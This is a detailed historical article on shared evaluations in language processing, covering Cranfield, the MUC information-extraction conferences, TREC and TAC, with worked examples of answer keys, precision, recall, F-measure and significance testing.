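# Shared evaluations in language understanding: MUC, TREC, TAC and the gold standard

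## How language research came to test systems on common data

A shared task is an evaluation in which several research groups run their systems on the same task and test data, and an organiser scores all the output in the same way. Three American series set the pattern for shared tasks in the computer processing of human language. In the Message Understanding Conferences (MUC, 1987 to 1998), systems pulled facts out of military messages and news reports. In the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC, since 1992), systems search large collections of documents. The Text Analysis Conference (TAC, from 2008) covered summarising, question answering and gathering facts about people and organisations.

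MUC, TREC and TAC all rely on human judgment. Sometimes annotators mark up texts or write the correct answers in advance, and their work becomes the gold standard, which MUC called the "answer key". At other times, assessors judge the systems' output after the groups submit it.

### Before the blind test

As late as the mid-1980s, research groups had no common way to find out how good their text-understanding programs were. *Evaluating Message Understanding Systems* (Chinchor, Lewis and Hirschman, 1993) describes formal evaluation before 1987 as "virtually nonexistent". Developers wrote a system and then debugged it on a set of real or invented sentences. Nobody ran a blind test, in which the system is frozen and then tested on data its developers have not seen. When developers repair a program until it handles fifty sentences, an outsider learns very little about how it will handle others.

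Without shared tests, researchers mostly just asserted their progress, at least as Church and Hestness (2019) remember it in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*. In 1988, Kenneth Church was about to publish a method for part-of-speech tagging (labelling each word as a noun, verb and so on) when colleagues told him that tagging, like the rest of syntax, was already considered solved. Groups had been promising their funders more in each proposal than in the last, and declaring the old problems solved whenever a grant ran out. Reviewers favoured papers from their own school. Church was on the side that won, so this account may be a little unfair to the other side, but it fits the drier description by Chinchor and colleagues.

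Researchers in the neighbouring field of information retrieval, the study of how to find documents that answer a request, were already testing systems on shared data in the 1960s, a practice they owed to a librarian.

### Cranfield

In the 1950s, experts on indexing argued mainly about philosophy. Each library classification reflected a view of how human knowledge is organized, and its defenders exchanged difficult examples such as "lead coatings on copper pipes", where the same words in another order mean something else. Robertson (2008), in *On the history of evaluation in IR*, describes how Cyril Cleverdon, librarian of the College of Aeronautics at Cranfield in England, tested rival schemes against each other. With money from the US National Science Foundation, Cleverdon had experts in each of four schemes index the documents and carry out the searches.

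Cleverdon also needed questions with known answers. The project asked a document's author to state the question that had prompted the work, and a search succeeded if it returned that document. The results, published in 1962, showed no huge differences between the four schemes. The faceted classification, which builds complex categories by combining simple ones, came last, but an analysis of the failures found that the layout of its card index was at fault, and with a different layout it came first. This surprised the schemes' supporters because it suggested that details of implementation could matter more than the principles they had been arguing over.

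Critics of the method objected that the questions looked artificial, that finding one known document was a poor test of a search, and that the procedure ignored how much irrelevant material came back with it. Cleverdon's second project, which ended in 1966, generated questions the same way but removed the source documents from the collection. One judge per question then decided which of the remaining documents were relevant, and the project did not try to make judges agree. To give the judges nearly everything that might be relevant, the project looked for candidates in several ways, including manual searches and a form of citation index. People continued to argue about whether it had succeeded. The project found that searching on combinations of ordinary words, left almost unchanged, worked best, which shocked many people at the time.

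The more durable product was the test collection, which combined a fixed set of documents, a set of topics (written statements of what a searcher wants to know), and judgments of which documents are relevant to which topic. Other people could use it, and Karen Spärck Jones, at Cambridge, based her first series of computer experiments on a machine-readable copy of the Cranfield data. When she repeated them on further collections, her method of weighting words held up, but some of her clustering results did not. A finding from one collection might therefore apply only to that collection. The obvious remedy was to use more and larger collections, but computing was expensive. In 1973 a single run over Cranfield's 1,400 documents took 11.2 minutes of processor time and cost $86.22.

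### ALPAC, Pierce and Wayne

Machine translation and speech recognition had more difficulty adopting common tests. In 1966 ALPAC, a US government advisory committee chaired by the Bell Labs engineer and executive John Pierce, published a sceptical review of machine translation research. *Principles of Evaluation in Natural Language Processing* (Paroubek, Chaudiron and Hirschman, 2007) blames the report for a long and drastic cut in American funding for translation research, and for making evaluation a forbidden subject among language researchers for years. Their reaction is understandable, since the one famous evaluation they knew had closed the laboratories.

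In 1969 Pierce criticized speech recognition research in "Whither Speech Recognition?", a letter to an acoustics journal. Pierce wrote that people in the field built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, and gained no sure knowledge from them. Pierce called the work "an experience, not an experiment", and also thought that glamour and deceit attracted the funding. A funding drought followed, which the linguist Mark Liberman dates from 1975 to 1986.

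Liberman gives the credit for ending it to Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Wayne proposed to fund research on condition that everyone worked towards a well-defined objective, on shared data, and that a neutral body scored the results. That body was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement laboratory, which had no system of its own to defend. Church and Hestness hold that no other kind of programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America. Nobody can test this claim, and both Church and Liberman admire Wayne. Still, the plan answered the strongest part of Pierce's complaint, because a sponsor who cannot tell a good system from a glamorous one can at least read a score that a third party has computed on data the builders had not seen.

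Neither engineers nor researchers liked testing systems on common data at first. Sceptical engineers said that you cannot turn water into gasoline, whatever you measure. Researchers said it was like being back in first grade, with someone telling you exactly what to do and then testing you over and over. According to Liberman, the approach won out because it worked. Sponsors could plot error rates falling from year to year, and researchers who had resented two tests a year began to test themselves every hour. Eventually groups without DARPA money asked to take part.

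The first evaluations of this new kind, in 1987, dealt with speech. Text understanding followed in May of that year, when a US Navy laboratory in San Diego held the first MUC. Six groups brought running systems and tried them on two messages they had not seen. The meeting had no defined task and no scores. According to Chinchor and colleagues, the participants asked for both afterwards, which suggests that sponsors did not simply force testing on unwilling scientists.

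### One round of an evaluation

The programmes set systems quite different tasks, but they all run a round in much the same way.

The organisers first define the task in guidelines that specify the input, the required output and what counts as correct. They then hand out training data, usually sample texts with correct answers, so that each group can adapt its system. Many evaluations include a dry run on a small set. Paroubek and colleagues note that dry-run scores do not count, because the rules may need fixing as well as the systems.

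The next step is a blind test. Each group freezes its system, receives the test data, and returns its output for the whole set, called a run, by a deadline. At MUC, a program compared the output with an answer key that people had written beforehand. TREC's collections are too large for people to write a key in advance, so assessors judge only documents that the submitted runs ranked near the top, a method called pooling. Finally, the participants check the results and meet at a workshop to explain what they built and where it failed.

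NIST's *Call for Participation* for TREC 2026 schedules the final guidelines for the spring and most run submissions for between June and August. Groups receive judgments and scores around the end of September, before a meeting in November. NIST publishes every run under the name of the organisation that sent it. It also forbids participants to use the results in advertising, which helps keep the workshop a place where people can admit to failures.

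The organisers repeat the evaluation the next year. Paroubek and colleagues think this repetition, on the same topics and with similar control tasks, helped the American programmes more than any single result did, because it showed sponsors how results changed from year to year.

### Precision, recall and F-measure

Most scores in these programmes derive from two fractions, precision and recall. Precision is the share of a system's results that are correct, and recall is the share of all the correct results that the system returned. Robertson describes recall as the ability to find the relevant documents and precision as the ability to weed out the others.

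Suppose an answer key lists ten facts in a news report. A system returns eight answers, six of which are correct. Its precision is 6/8, or 0.75, and its recall is 6/10, or 0.60. The two wrong answers lower its precision, and the four facts it missed lower its recall.

Precision or recall alone is easy to inflate. A system that returns only its highest-scoring answer may reach a precision of 1.0 with a recall of 0.1, and a system that returns every possible answer gets perfect recall and very low precision. Going further down a ranked list of search results tends to raise recall and lower precision, because it usually brings in more right answers and more wrong ones. This trade-off need not hold between systems. *Survey of the Message Understanding Conferences*, by Sundheim and Chinchor, found that in the MUC results up to 1992, systems with higher recall usually had higher precision too.

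To rank systems by one number, evaluators combine the fractions in the F-measure, their harmonic mean. With P for precision and R for recall:

F = 2PR / (P + R)

For the system above, this gives 0.90 / 1.35, or about 0.67. The harmonic mean is used because it stays close to the lower of its two inputs. The cautious system with one correct fact would get 0.55 from an ordinary average, but its F-measure is 0.18.

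A weight, written β, allows for users who care more about one kind of error:

F = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

With β = 1, this is the formula above. With β = 2, which favours recall, the example system's score falls to about 0.63, and with β = 0.5, which favours precision, it rises to 0.71. Someone has to choose the weight, and the choice can change which of two systems scores higher.

### The programmes and where they stand

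| Series | Years | Organiser | Sponsors | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUC | 1987–1998 | US Navy laboratory in San Diego, with the contractor SAIC | DARPA | First of its kind for text understanding |
| TREC | 1992 to the present | NIST | NIST, with DARPA at the start | Cranfield experiments; DARPA's Tipster programme |
| ACE | 1999–2008 | NIST | US government agencies | MUC |
| DUC | 2001–2007 | NIST | DARPA | DARPA's TIDES programme |
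| TAC | 2008–2023 | NIST | NIST, with other federal agencies | TREC and DUC |

The two traditions came together in TREC. Donna Harman of NIST introduced the first conference with two complaints about thirty years of retrieval experiments, in a passage that Language Log's *TREC* (2025) reprints. Research groups had made no concerted effort to use the same data and measures, and their collections were too small to prove anything about real-world searching. Harman wanted a million documents of half a dozen kinds, when most research used hundreds or thousands. Liberman, who helped to assemble them, remembers truckloads of magnetic tape in nearly unreadable formats. The published collection held 1,077,909 documents from sources including newspapers, patents and government records.

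Automatic Content Extraction (ACE) took over MUC's task of finding people, organisations, relations and events in text, while the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC) covered summarising. DUC grew out of TIDES, a DARPA programme on handling information in several languages, whose planners began designing a long-term evaluation of summaries in March 2000, according to an account on Patrick Durusau's blog. NIST then formed TAC from DUC and parts of TREC. NIST's *TAC 2008 Preface* emphasises advancing the state of the art and says competitive benchmarking is not the main purpose. TAC continued to receive outside funding, and NIST's *Text Analysis Conference (TAC) 2018* lists the Department of Defense and the National Institutes of Health as supporters.

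TAC was last held in 2023, and NIST has since merged it back into TREC. At least one track (a task within a year's programme) moved to TREC. In that track, systems that rewrote biomedical abstracts in plain language competed at TAC in 2023 and at TREC in 2024.

TREC continues. According to Soboroff and Awad's *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference* (2026), participation grew from 22 groups in 1992 to a peak of 121 in 2011, fell to 46 in 2023 and recovered to 73 in 2025. The 2025 meeting took place online in December, after what they call an "uncertain and challenging calendar". NIST's *TREC 2026* (2026) lists that year's conference for 16 to 18 November, with seven tracks. In several tracks, systems write an answer from documents they have found, and one track, AutoJudge, tests language models as substitutes for human assessors.

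NIST has also invited track proposals for 2027, with a new caution about funding. It still hopes to provide human assessors for as many tracks as it can, but its *Call for Track Proposals for TREC 2027* (2026) requires every track, old or new, to have a plan for topics and relevance judgments that "does not rely on NIST resources".

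## Filling templates from news reports: MUC-1 to MUC-5

Grishman and Sundheim recall in *Message Understanding Conference* that each group at the 1987 meeting in San Diego had designed its own format for recording what a message contained, so the groups had no common output to compare. For the second conference, in 1989, the organisers gave everyone the same form to fill in.

They called the form a template. Each template describes one event, and each of its fields, called slots, holds one kind of fact, such as the type of event, who did it, when and where it happened, or what effect it had. A system reads a message, determines whether it reports any events of the required kind, and fills in a template for each one, much as a clerk updates a database from incoming reports.

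Sundheim (1992), in *Overview of the Fourth Message Understanding Evaluation and Conference*, concedes that filling in a template is a more limited challenge than working out everything a text contains. Its practical advantage is that a person can fill in the same template from the same message, and anyone can then compare that copy with the program's without knowing how the program works.

The MUC-2 template had ten slots and covered ship sightings and naval engagements. Eight groups took part, and each scored its own output by hand on a final blind test of five messages. Chinchor and colleagues report that the groups applied the guidelines so differently that everyone agreed a stricter procedure was needed. Sundheim wrote in *Overview of the Third Message Understanding Evaluation and Conference* that it was inadvisable to publicise the results because the test was so small and the scoring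 method so crude.

### The terrorism task

MUC-3, held in 1991, was the first of the conferences whose scores the organisers were ready to publish. The texts now came from the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, a US government agency that collected and translated foreign news, and dealt with political violence in Latin America. The organisers gathered them by searching a database for texts that contained the name of one of nine countries and a word such as "kidnap", "bomb" or "explosion". They set aside 1,300 texts for training and 100 for the final test.

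About half of the messages were irrelevant. Some had been included because of phrases such as "social explosion", and others concerned ordinary crime or war. A system therefore had to determine when to leave the form empty. The form for an incident had 18 slots, some filled with words copied from the text and others with a choice from a fixed list, or with a number, date or place in a standard format.

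Each of the 1,300 training messages needed an answer key. The Navy laboratory wrote the first 100 keys, and the participants shared out the rest in overlapping blocks of 75. Groups had to agree on the keys for messages they had in common. The work took each site at least two person-weeks, but Sundheim thought it was useful because it taught the groups the task and gave the organisers early feedback on it. The laboratory wrote the answer key for the test without the participants' help.

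### Three attacks in Medellín

One of the 100 test messages is a Colombian television report of 7 September 1989, which Chinchor and colleagues print together with its key. The reporter, Maribel Osorio, mentions three attacks in Medellín: one on a bank the night before, one with dynamite thrown at a police station, and one with a bomb that went off in a fast-food restaurant shortly before five in the afternoon. Anyone who understands the report knows about all three attacks, but the key has templates for only two.

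The key omits the police station because MUC-3 defined a terrorist act as a violent act with political aims and a motive of intimidation, and counted attacks on the police, the military or guerrilla groups as guerrilla warfare. The dynamite attack on the station involved no civilians, so it fell outside the task. The key does list a policeman among the human targets of the restaurant bombing, because the shock wave from that bomb threw him to the ground.

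These are the main entries in the two templates:

| Slot | Bank | Restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 6 September, or 6–7 September | 7 September |
| Type of incident | ATTACK | BOMBING |
| Category | TERRORIST ACT (optional) | TERRORIST ACT |
| Individual perpetrators | blank | "TWO MEN" or "MEN" |
| Physical target | "BANK" | "FAST-FOOD RESTAURANT", "PRESTO INSTALLATIONS" or "RESTAURANT" |
| Human targets | blank | "PEOPLE" and "POLICEMAN" |
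| Number of human targets | blank | 36 |
| Effect on physical target | SOME DAMAGE | SOME DAMAGE |
| Effect on human targets | blank | Injury to the policeman, none to the people |

The key allows for doubt in two ways. Where several answers are equally good, it lists them as alternatives, and a system needs to give only one. Osorio describes the restaurant in three ways, and the key accepts any of them. It also accepts two dates for the bank attack, because she says it happened "last night", which could mean the 6th or the night of the 6th to the 7th. Where annotators were unsure whether a slot should be filled, they marked the answer as optional, and a system was not penalized for leaving it out. The category of the bank attack is optional, presumably because Osorio gives no hint of who attacked the bank or why. Annotators could also mark a whole template as optional.

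The number 36 does not appear in the report. It is the "approximately 35" people in the restaurant plus the policeman, so a system had to assume that the policeman was not one of the 35. For MUC-4, the organisers required systems to fill in a total only where the text stated one.

### What the rules decided

Much of the answer key followed from task rules that a system could not have worked out from the news reports alone, however carefully it read them. If a report described a bomb killing one of its targets, MUC-3 in 1991 required two templates, one for the bombing and one for a murder. MUC-4 in 1992 required only one template for the same report.

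Other rules concerned what was worth reporting. An incident more than two months old did not count unless the article added something new about it, such as a fresh suspect. A remark that over a hundred bombings had taken place in the past fortnight did not count either, because it did not identify a particular incident. The rules also left some cases unsettled. Sundheim gives the example of an attack on a "naval attaché", which was relevant if the annotator classed him as a diplomat but not if he was classed as active military.

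The organisers designed these rules to imitate the work of an analyst who follows terrorism and wants recent, specific news. But an analyst who misjudges one borderline rule still knows the facts, whereas a program that did so discarded the whole template. Sundheim acknowledged after MUC-3 that systems had lost all credit for incidents that their internal analysis had got largely right, and that an evaluation needed to be more lenient than real life. A low score could therefore come from poor reading or from misapplying the rules, and the total alone did not show which.

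### How the scorer worked

From MUC-3 on, a program did most of the marking. It first aligned the templates in the system's output with those in the key, since a message could have several of each, in any order. It ignored the numbers on the templates and looked for the pairing whose slots agreed best.

At MUC-3 the program paired templates too generously. It would pair two templates about completely different incidents if that improved the score, so a system could earn credit for details that agreed by coincidence. For MUC-4 the organisers required a minimum of shared content, including at least a partial match on the type of incident. This created a smaller problem. Because ATTACK was the general category, a system that answered ATTACK for a bombing got a partial match, but a system that answered BOMBING for an attack got none. The program then left the templates unpaired, and a single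 wrong word counted as both a spurious template and a missing one. Sundheim thought this too harsh, though it seldom affected scores much in practice.

After pairing the templates, the program sorted each fill into one of six categories. The last column gives the counts for a hypothetical system scored against a key with ten fills.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The system's fill matches the key | 5 |
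| Partial | It comes close | 2 |
| Incorrect | It does not match | 1 |
| Missing | The key has a fill and the system left a blank | 2 |
| Spurious | The system has a fill and the key has a blank | 4 |
| Noncommittal | Both are blank | not scored |

The scoring program recognised exact matches on its own. For most other cases, it showed the system's fill and the answer key's to a person, who gave full, half or no credit according to written guidelines. In a message about the kidnapping of Senator Federico Estrada Velez, "VELEZ" with the word "LEADER" might earn half credit, as would "COLOMBIA" where the key also named the city. Each group first scored its own output. After the conference, two volunteers rescored everything with the groups' names removed, and their scores became the official ones.

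Chinchor (1991), in *MUC-3 Evaluation Metrics*, sets out the arithmetic. "Possible" is the number of fills the system should have produced, and "actual" is the number it did produce:

possible = correct + partial + incorrect + missing

actual = correct + partial + incorrect + spurious

In the example, possible is 5 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 10 and actual is 5 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 12. Each partial fill earns half a point, so the system has 5 + (0.5 × 2) = 6 points. Then:

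recall = points / possible = 6/10 = 0.60

precision = points / actual = 6/12 = 0.50

overgeneration = spurious / actual = 4/12 = 0.33

The F-measure, which the organisers added at MUC-4, comes to 0.60 / 1.10, or about 0.55.

Overgeneration has no counterpart in information retrieval. A search engine cannot return more documents than the collection holds, but an extraction system can invent any number of facts, and Chinchor explains that the organisers introduced the measure to discourage this. For a similar reason, the scorer did not count a slot as correct when both the system and the answer key left it blank. Leaving a slot empty is sometimes right, but immature systems left most slots empty because they had found nothing to put there. *MUC-5 Evaluation Metrics* (Chinchor and Sundheim, 1993) reports that counting these shared blanks as correct would have changed the rank of all 17 MUC-4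 systems on one of the two test sets.

An optional fill counts toward the "possible" total only if the system attempts it, so two systems scored against the same key can have slightly different denominators.

It was harder to decide how to score whole templates that were missing or spurious. The official MUC-3 method penalised a system for every slot in a template it missed, but for only one slot, the template's number, in a template it invented. Suppose that the four spurious fills in the example all belong to a template that the system invented for the Medellín police station. Leaving the number slot aside, the MUC-3 method would not count them, and precision would rise from 0.50 to 6/8, or 0.75. At MUC-4 the organisers adopted a stricter official method that would count all four.

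Developers seem to have worked on reducing overgeneration once it began to lower their scores. Sundheim compared the output of the eleven systems that took part in both MUC-3 and MUC-4. Their average overgeneration fell by 12 percentage points between the two evaluations under the strict scoring method, but rose by two under the old one.

For MUC-5 the official score changed again, to an error rate. It divides the wrong fills, with partial ones counting as half wrong, by all the fills in play:

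error = (incorrect + 0.5 × partial + missing + spurious) / (correct + partial + incorrect + missing + spurious)

The example system has an error rate of 8/14, or 0.57. Chinchor and Sundheim argue that an incorrect fill lowers both recall and precision, as if the system had missed one fact and invented another, when it may only have got one fact wrong. The error rate counts it once. They construct two systems that have the same error rate, 73%, but F-measures of about 0.30 and 0.37, because the one with the lower F-measure makes more substitutions and leaves fewer gaps. Their argument is reasonable, but the two measures ranked the real MUC-5 systems identically.

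### Telling skill from luck

MUC-3 tested fifteen systems on a hundred messages, so some of the gaps between their scores could easily have been due to chance. The usual statistical tests require some knowledge of how the scores are distributed, which nobody had. Chinchor and colleagues therefore used approximate randomization, which relies on computation instead of that knowledge.

Take two systems whose recall differs by some amount. If neither is really better, it should not matter which system produced which result, so one can swap their results at random and see what happens. For each of the 100 messages the program tosses a simulated coin, and on heads it exchanges the two systems' counts for that message. It then adds up the counts for the two scrambled systems and works out the difference in recall between them. It does this 9,999 times. If n is the number of shuffles in which the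 difference was at least as large as the real one, the significance level is:

p = (n + 1) / (9,999 + 1)

A low p means that chance would rarely produce so large a gap. The same procedure works for precision.

The test depends on how consistent a system's advantage is across messages, as two invented comparisons show. System A gets 15 fills right out of 20 on each of 50 relevant messages, for a precision of 75%. System B matches it except on one message, where it gets none right, and scores 73.5%. However the coin falls, one of the two shuffled systems will contain the bad message, so every shuffle gives a difference of 1.5 points, p is 1, and the difference is not significant. System C gets 18 out of 20 on all 50 messages. Shuffling A with C gives each shuffled system a mix of 15s and 18s, which almost always narrows the gap, so p is close to zero. Because consistency matters, no fixed number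 of points makes a difference significant.

Fifteen systems make 105 pairs. This is how many of them differed at two thresholds:

| Threshold for p | Both recall and precision differ | Only one differs | Neither differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 62 | 41 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 33 | 60 | 12 |

The stricter row is more reliable, and Chinchor and colleagues prefer it. They ran 210 comparisons, two for each pair of systems, and at a threshold of 0.10 about 21 would look significant even if all the systems were equally good. At 0.01, most pairs still differed on at least one measure, but one system was significantly better on both recall and precision in only 25 of the 105 pairs. For the rest, the test did not show which system was better overall, and Sundheim admits that MUC-3 had no scientific grounds for preferring a system with 50% recall and 50% precision to one with 30% recall and 70% precision.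 MUC-4 used the F-measure to address this problem.

The test also assumes that the hundred messages are independent trials, but they were only partly independent. Of the 128 filled templates in the key, at least 30 described the same real event as another template. If a system's success depends more on the event than on the wording, there were effectively fewer than a hundred trials, and the test overstated the significance of some differences. Some events also appeared in both the training and test messages. The word "Jesuits" was a very good predictor of MURDER because so many of the articles described one particular attack. A system could use that word to score better without understanding the text, but this would stop working once the news turned to other events.

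MUC-4 checked for this by testing the systems on 100 messages from the same period as the training data and 100 from 1988, when the news from the region was different. Ten of the 17 systems got a higher F-measure on the older messages, and no system moved more than two places in the ranking. This is reassuring, but the older messages were easier, with fewer incidents in each, and Sundheim acknowledges that this may have hidden a real drop in performance.

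### From MUC-3 to MUC-5

The task grew with each conference:

| Conference | Subject | Systems | Slots | Official scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUC-1, 1987 | Naval messages | 6 | no template | None |
| MUC-2, 1989 | Naval messages | 8 | 10 | By hand, at each site |
| MUC-3, 1991 | Terrorism in Latin America | 15 | 18 | Recall and precision, lenient on spurious templates |
| MUC-4, 1992 | Terrorism in Latin America | 17 | 24 | Recall and precision, strict on spurious templates |
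| MUC-5, 1993 | Joint ventures; microelectronics | 17 | 47 for joint ventures | Error rate |

At MUC-3, the leading group of systems had a recall of 40 to 50% and a precision of 55 to 65%. Every system had higher precision than recall, and none got past 51% recall. The leaders did much better on easy slots such as the type of incident, where they reached 70 to 80% recall and 80 to 85% precision.

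MUC-4 kept MUC-3's subject and most of its template, so the organisers could measure progress between the two. They converted the returning systems' MUC-3 output to the new format, scored it under the new rules, and compared it with the same groups' output on a new test set. Ten of the eleven systems had improved, typically by about ten points of F-measure, and two by at least twice that, although the new messages were slightly harder. The best system at MUC-4 had an F-measure of 0.56 on the newer test messages.

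It is less clear what had improved. The groups had spent another year on the same kind of article, and Sundheim reports that they felt strongly that time limited them more than technology did. The amount of work a group could put in was one of the better predictors of its score. Such gains may come from more hand-written knowledge about Latin American terrorism, which is of little use for processing texts on other subjects.

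MUC-5 was part of DARPA's Tipster programme and covered two new subjects, business joint ventures and microchip manufacturing, each in English and Japanese. Sundheim (1993), in *TIPSTER/MUC-5 Information Extraction System Evaluation*, counts thirteen participants besides the programme's own contractors, some of them from Japan, Canada and Britain. The organisers hoped that working in more than one language and subject would push the contractors towards designs that did not depend on a particular language or subject.

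They also replaced the flat template. In the old format, each event had a single form, which was awkward when a bombing had several victims, each with a name, an occupation and an injury. Annotators had to link the entries with cross-references, which complicated the scoring. In the new format, the template for an event pointed to separate templates for the companies, people and products involved. This was tidier but much larger. The joint venture task alone had 11 kinds of template with 47 slots, and more than 40 pages of documentation.

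According to Grishman and Sundheim, the best overall result by a system was 57% recall and 64% precision, or an F-measure of about 0.60. On the four core types of template, the best result was 73% and 74%, not so far below the best human analyst's 82% and 84% in a separate study described by Sundheim and Chinchor.

The problem was the amount of work and money these results had required. Most groups worked on MUC-5 for six months, and the Tipster contractors for considerably longer, while the government spent heavily on preparing the data. A customer who wanted facts about another kind of event would have to pay for much of this work again. Grishman and Sundheim doubted that many applications could justify employing one or more developers for half a year. Much of the effort had gone into details of joint ventures and microchips, and they could not tell whether the underlying technology had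 advanced much. They were especially unsure because the systems were moving towards shallow matching of local word patterns.

In December 1993 DARPA brought researchers and officials together to plan the next conference. They wanted components that would be useful on any subject, systems that a group could adapt to a new kind of event in a few weeks, and more work on deeper understanding. For the event task, they went back to a template closer in size to the 1989 one.

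## Testing parts of understanding separately: names and coreference in MUC-6 and MUC-7

The planners of MUC-6 had three aims and designed at least one test for each, and groups could choose which tests to enter. They chose name recognition to find components that would work on any subject. They used a new, smaller event template to test whether a group could move its system to a new subject quickly, and kept the subject secret until about a month before the results were due. They planned three tests of deeper understanding, but only coreference, the linking of expressions that refer to the same thing, survived.

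### Four tasks on one newspaper article

In *Design of the MUC-6 Evaluation*, Grishman and Sundheim illustrate the tasks with a *Wall Street Journal* article about the advertising agency McCann-Erickson, where John Dooner was about to succeed Robert James as chief executive.

In the named entity task, a system marks every name of a person, organisation or place, along with dates, times, sums of money and percentages. One sentence in the article concerns talks between Dooner and the head of another agency. The answer key marks five expressions in it:

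| Expression | Type |
|---|---|
| Dooner | Person |
| Martin Puris | Person |
| Ammirati & Puris | Organisation |
| McCann | Organisation |
| $400 million | Money |

In the template element task, a system produces one record for each person or organisation, using facts from anywhere in the article. An organisation's record has six slots. Coca-Cola's record contains the name, the alias "Coke", the type (company), the city of Atlanta and the country, the United States. The slot for a descriptive phrase is empty. The passage does not mention the country, but the rules allow a system to infer it from the city.

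The scenario template task is a smaller version of the old MUC task. The event was a change of senior managers. McCann had hired Peter Kim from a rival agency, J. Walter Thompson, and the key records the post, the company, that Kim was joining rather than leaving, that he had already started, and where he came from. Kim and the two agencies appear as template elements, so a group could write the code for people and organisations once and reuse it for other kinds of event.

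For coreference, a system numbers each expression and adds a pointer to another expression for the same thing. James owned a framed newspaper page about the 1987 stock market crash, and according to the article, he "framed it and kept it by his desk". In the key, "he" points to "Mr. James", "his" points to "he", and both uses of "it" point to "a framed page" in the previous sentence. The key marks the first "it" as optional, presumably because James cannot have framed a page that was already framed.

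### The abandoned tests

To counter the drift towards shallow pattern matching, the planners wanted to test some of the steps they thought real understanding required. Their three tests, together called SemEval for "semantic evaluation", covered coreference, word senses and predicate-argument structure, which is roughly who did what to whom in each sentence. The committee knew it was making assumptions about how a program ought to work. Grishman and Sundheim concede that the technology might develop quite differently and turn the tests into "irrelevant distractions".

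In the spring of 1994, volunteers, mostly MUC veterans, tried the draft rules on one short newspaper article and had trouble with all three tests.

For word senses, the annotators assigned every noun, verb, adjective and adverb a meaning from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups words by sense. Some of WordNet's distinctions were so fine that the annotators could not apply them consistently. For predicate-argument structure, they drew a tree of the grammatical relations in each sentence. The whole group had to settle a new question for almost every construction more complicated than a simple clause or noun phrase. The coreference rules originally covered part-whole and set-subset relations as well as identity, and the annotators had trouble finding these relations and telling them apart.

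At a meeting in June 1994 the organisers decided to keep only coreference from the proposed tests of deeper understanding, and they later limited it to identity. They thought its problems were the easiest to solve and were convinced that extraction depended on it. They dropped predicate-argument structure because most extraction systems did not build it in full, and word senses because these cause less trouble when all the articles are about one subject. These reasons were sensible, but the remaining test measured only an ability that existing extraction systems already needed.

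Over the following winter, volunteers each annotated 25 articles from the *Wall Street Journal*. They resolved the problems with names fairly easily, but found it very difficult to write precise and consistent rules for coreference, even for identity. Grishman and Sundheim remark that this should have surprised nobody, since philosophers had been arguing about reference for centuries.

Sundheim, in *Overview of Results of the MUC-6 Evaluation*, compares two annotators who independently marked coreference in the same 17 articles. One annotator had 80% recall and 82% precision when scored with the other's work as the key, with no correction for chance agreement. They had overlooked some phrases, read vague rules differently, and made different choices where the article was ambiguous. Most of the errors concerned descriptions such as "the company", and few involved names or pronouns. The notation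 also could not link a pronoun to two people named separately, or record two possible readings. In the final key, more than a tenth of the links were optional.

### Results at MUC-6

Sixteen groups took part in the formal test in the autumn of 1995. Fifteen entered the named entity task, eleven template elements, nine scenario templates and seven coreference. These are the best results, with the agreement between two annotators on part of the test set:

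| Task | Best recall and precision | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Named entity | 96% and 97% | F-measure of 97% |
| Template element | 75% and 86% | F-measure of 93% |
| Scenario template | 47% and 70% | About 83% |
| Coreference | 59% and 72% | 80% recall, 82% precision |

The result for names surprised the organisers. Half of the 20 system versions had an F-measure above 90%, and the best one, from the company SRA, practically matched the annotators. The human standard was uncertain, though. *MUC-7 Evaluation of IE Technology* (Marsh and Perzanowski, 1998) lists a second annotator's MUC-6 score as only 93.18%, which six of the system versions beat. When scores are this high, mistakes in the answer key start to affect the results, as later corrections to other named-entity data confirmed.

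The test was also fairly easy. It used 30 articles from one newspaper, in which capital letters showed where most of the names were. When SRA ran its system on the same articles in all capitals, recall fell to 85% and precision to 89%. Some of the remaining mistakes came from using too little context. Systems commonly marked "60 pounds" as a sum of money, although the article was describing Dooner's weight loss. In the template element task, six of the eleven systems mistook the agency J. Walter Thompson for a person.

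Template elements were harder because a system had to collect facts from different places and attach them to the right organisation. The best system had only 38% recall and 51% precision on descriptive phrases, partly because the scorer accepted only exact matches. On people, whose records contained little more than a name and a title, the best result was 95% for both recall and precision.

The scenario results supported the organisers' hopes for portability. After a month's work, the best system had an F-measure of 56%. The best scores on the English tasks at MUC-5, where most groups had worked for six months, were 53% and 49%. Sundheim thinks it reasonable to see this as progress, but nobody had worked out how the tasks compared in difficulty. The smaller template alone would have saved the groups some work.

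The scores also hid some bad failures. Only two systems produced anything recognisable for Peter Kim's appointment, partly because many did not treat "hired" as a sign that someone had taken a new post. The best attempt listed Kim as vice chairman of WPP Group, which owned the agency he had just left. Some of the slots were a poor test of the systems, since even the annotators struggled with them. The slot for whether a manager was already in the job needed an appendix of rules.

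MUC-6 did less for the third aim. Grishman and Sundheim report that most systems used a series of pattern matchers, first for names and then for events. SemEval had been meant to encourage an alternative to this design. Most scenario scores fell within a narrow range, which suggested to Grishman and Sundheim that many groups had solved the same easy cases and got stuck on the same hard ones.

### A change of subject at MUC-7

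The last MUC took place in 1998, with 18 groups, eight of them from outside the United States. The articles came from the *New York Times* news service. The organisers added a fifth task, template relations, which covered who works for an organisation, what it makes and where it is. One answer links Captain Dennis Gillespie, the commander of an air wing, to the Navy as his employer.

Chinchor's *Overview of MUC-7/MET-2* gives the best F-measure for each task. The table rounds them up to the next whole number, except for the MUC-6 coreference figure, which follows from the recall and precision above.

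| Task | MUC-6 | MUC-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Named entity | 97% | 94% |
| Template element | 80% | 87% |
| Template relation | not tested | 76% |
| Scenario template | 57% | 51% |
| Coreference | 65% | 62% |

For names, groups developed their systems on articles about air crashes, and the organisers tested them on articles about launches of rockets and other vehicles. The best system scored 93.39%, while two annotators scored 97.60% and 96.95%. Both annotators were significantly better than every system, so the systems no longer appeared to match people. The change of subject was probably one cause, since groups did worse than they had in development and scores in Chinese and Japanese suffered similarly. But the rules now also required systems to mark relative times such as "within six months", so the fall from MUC-6 may not be due to the subject alone.

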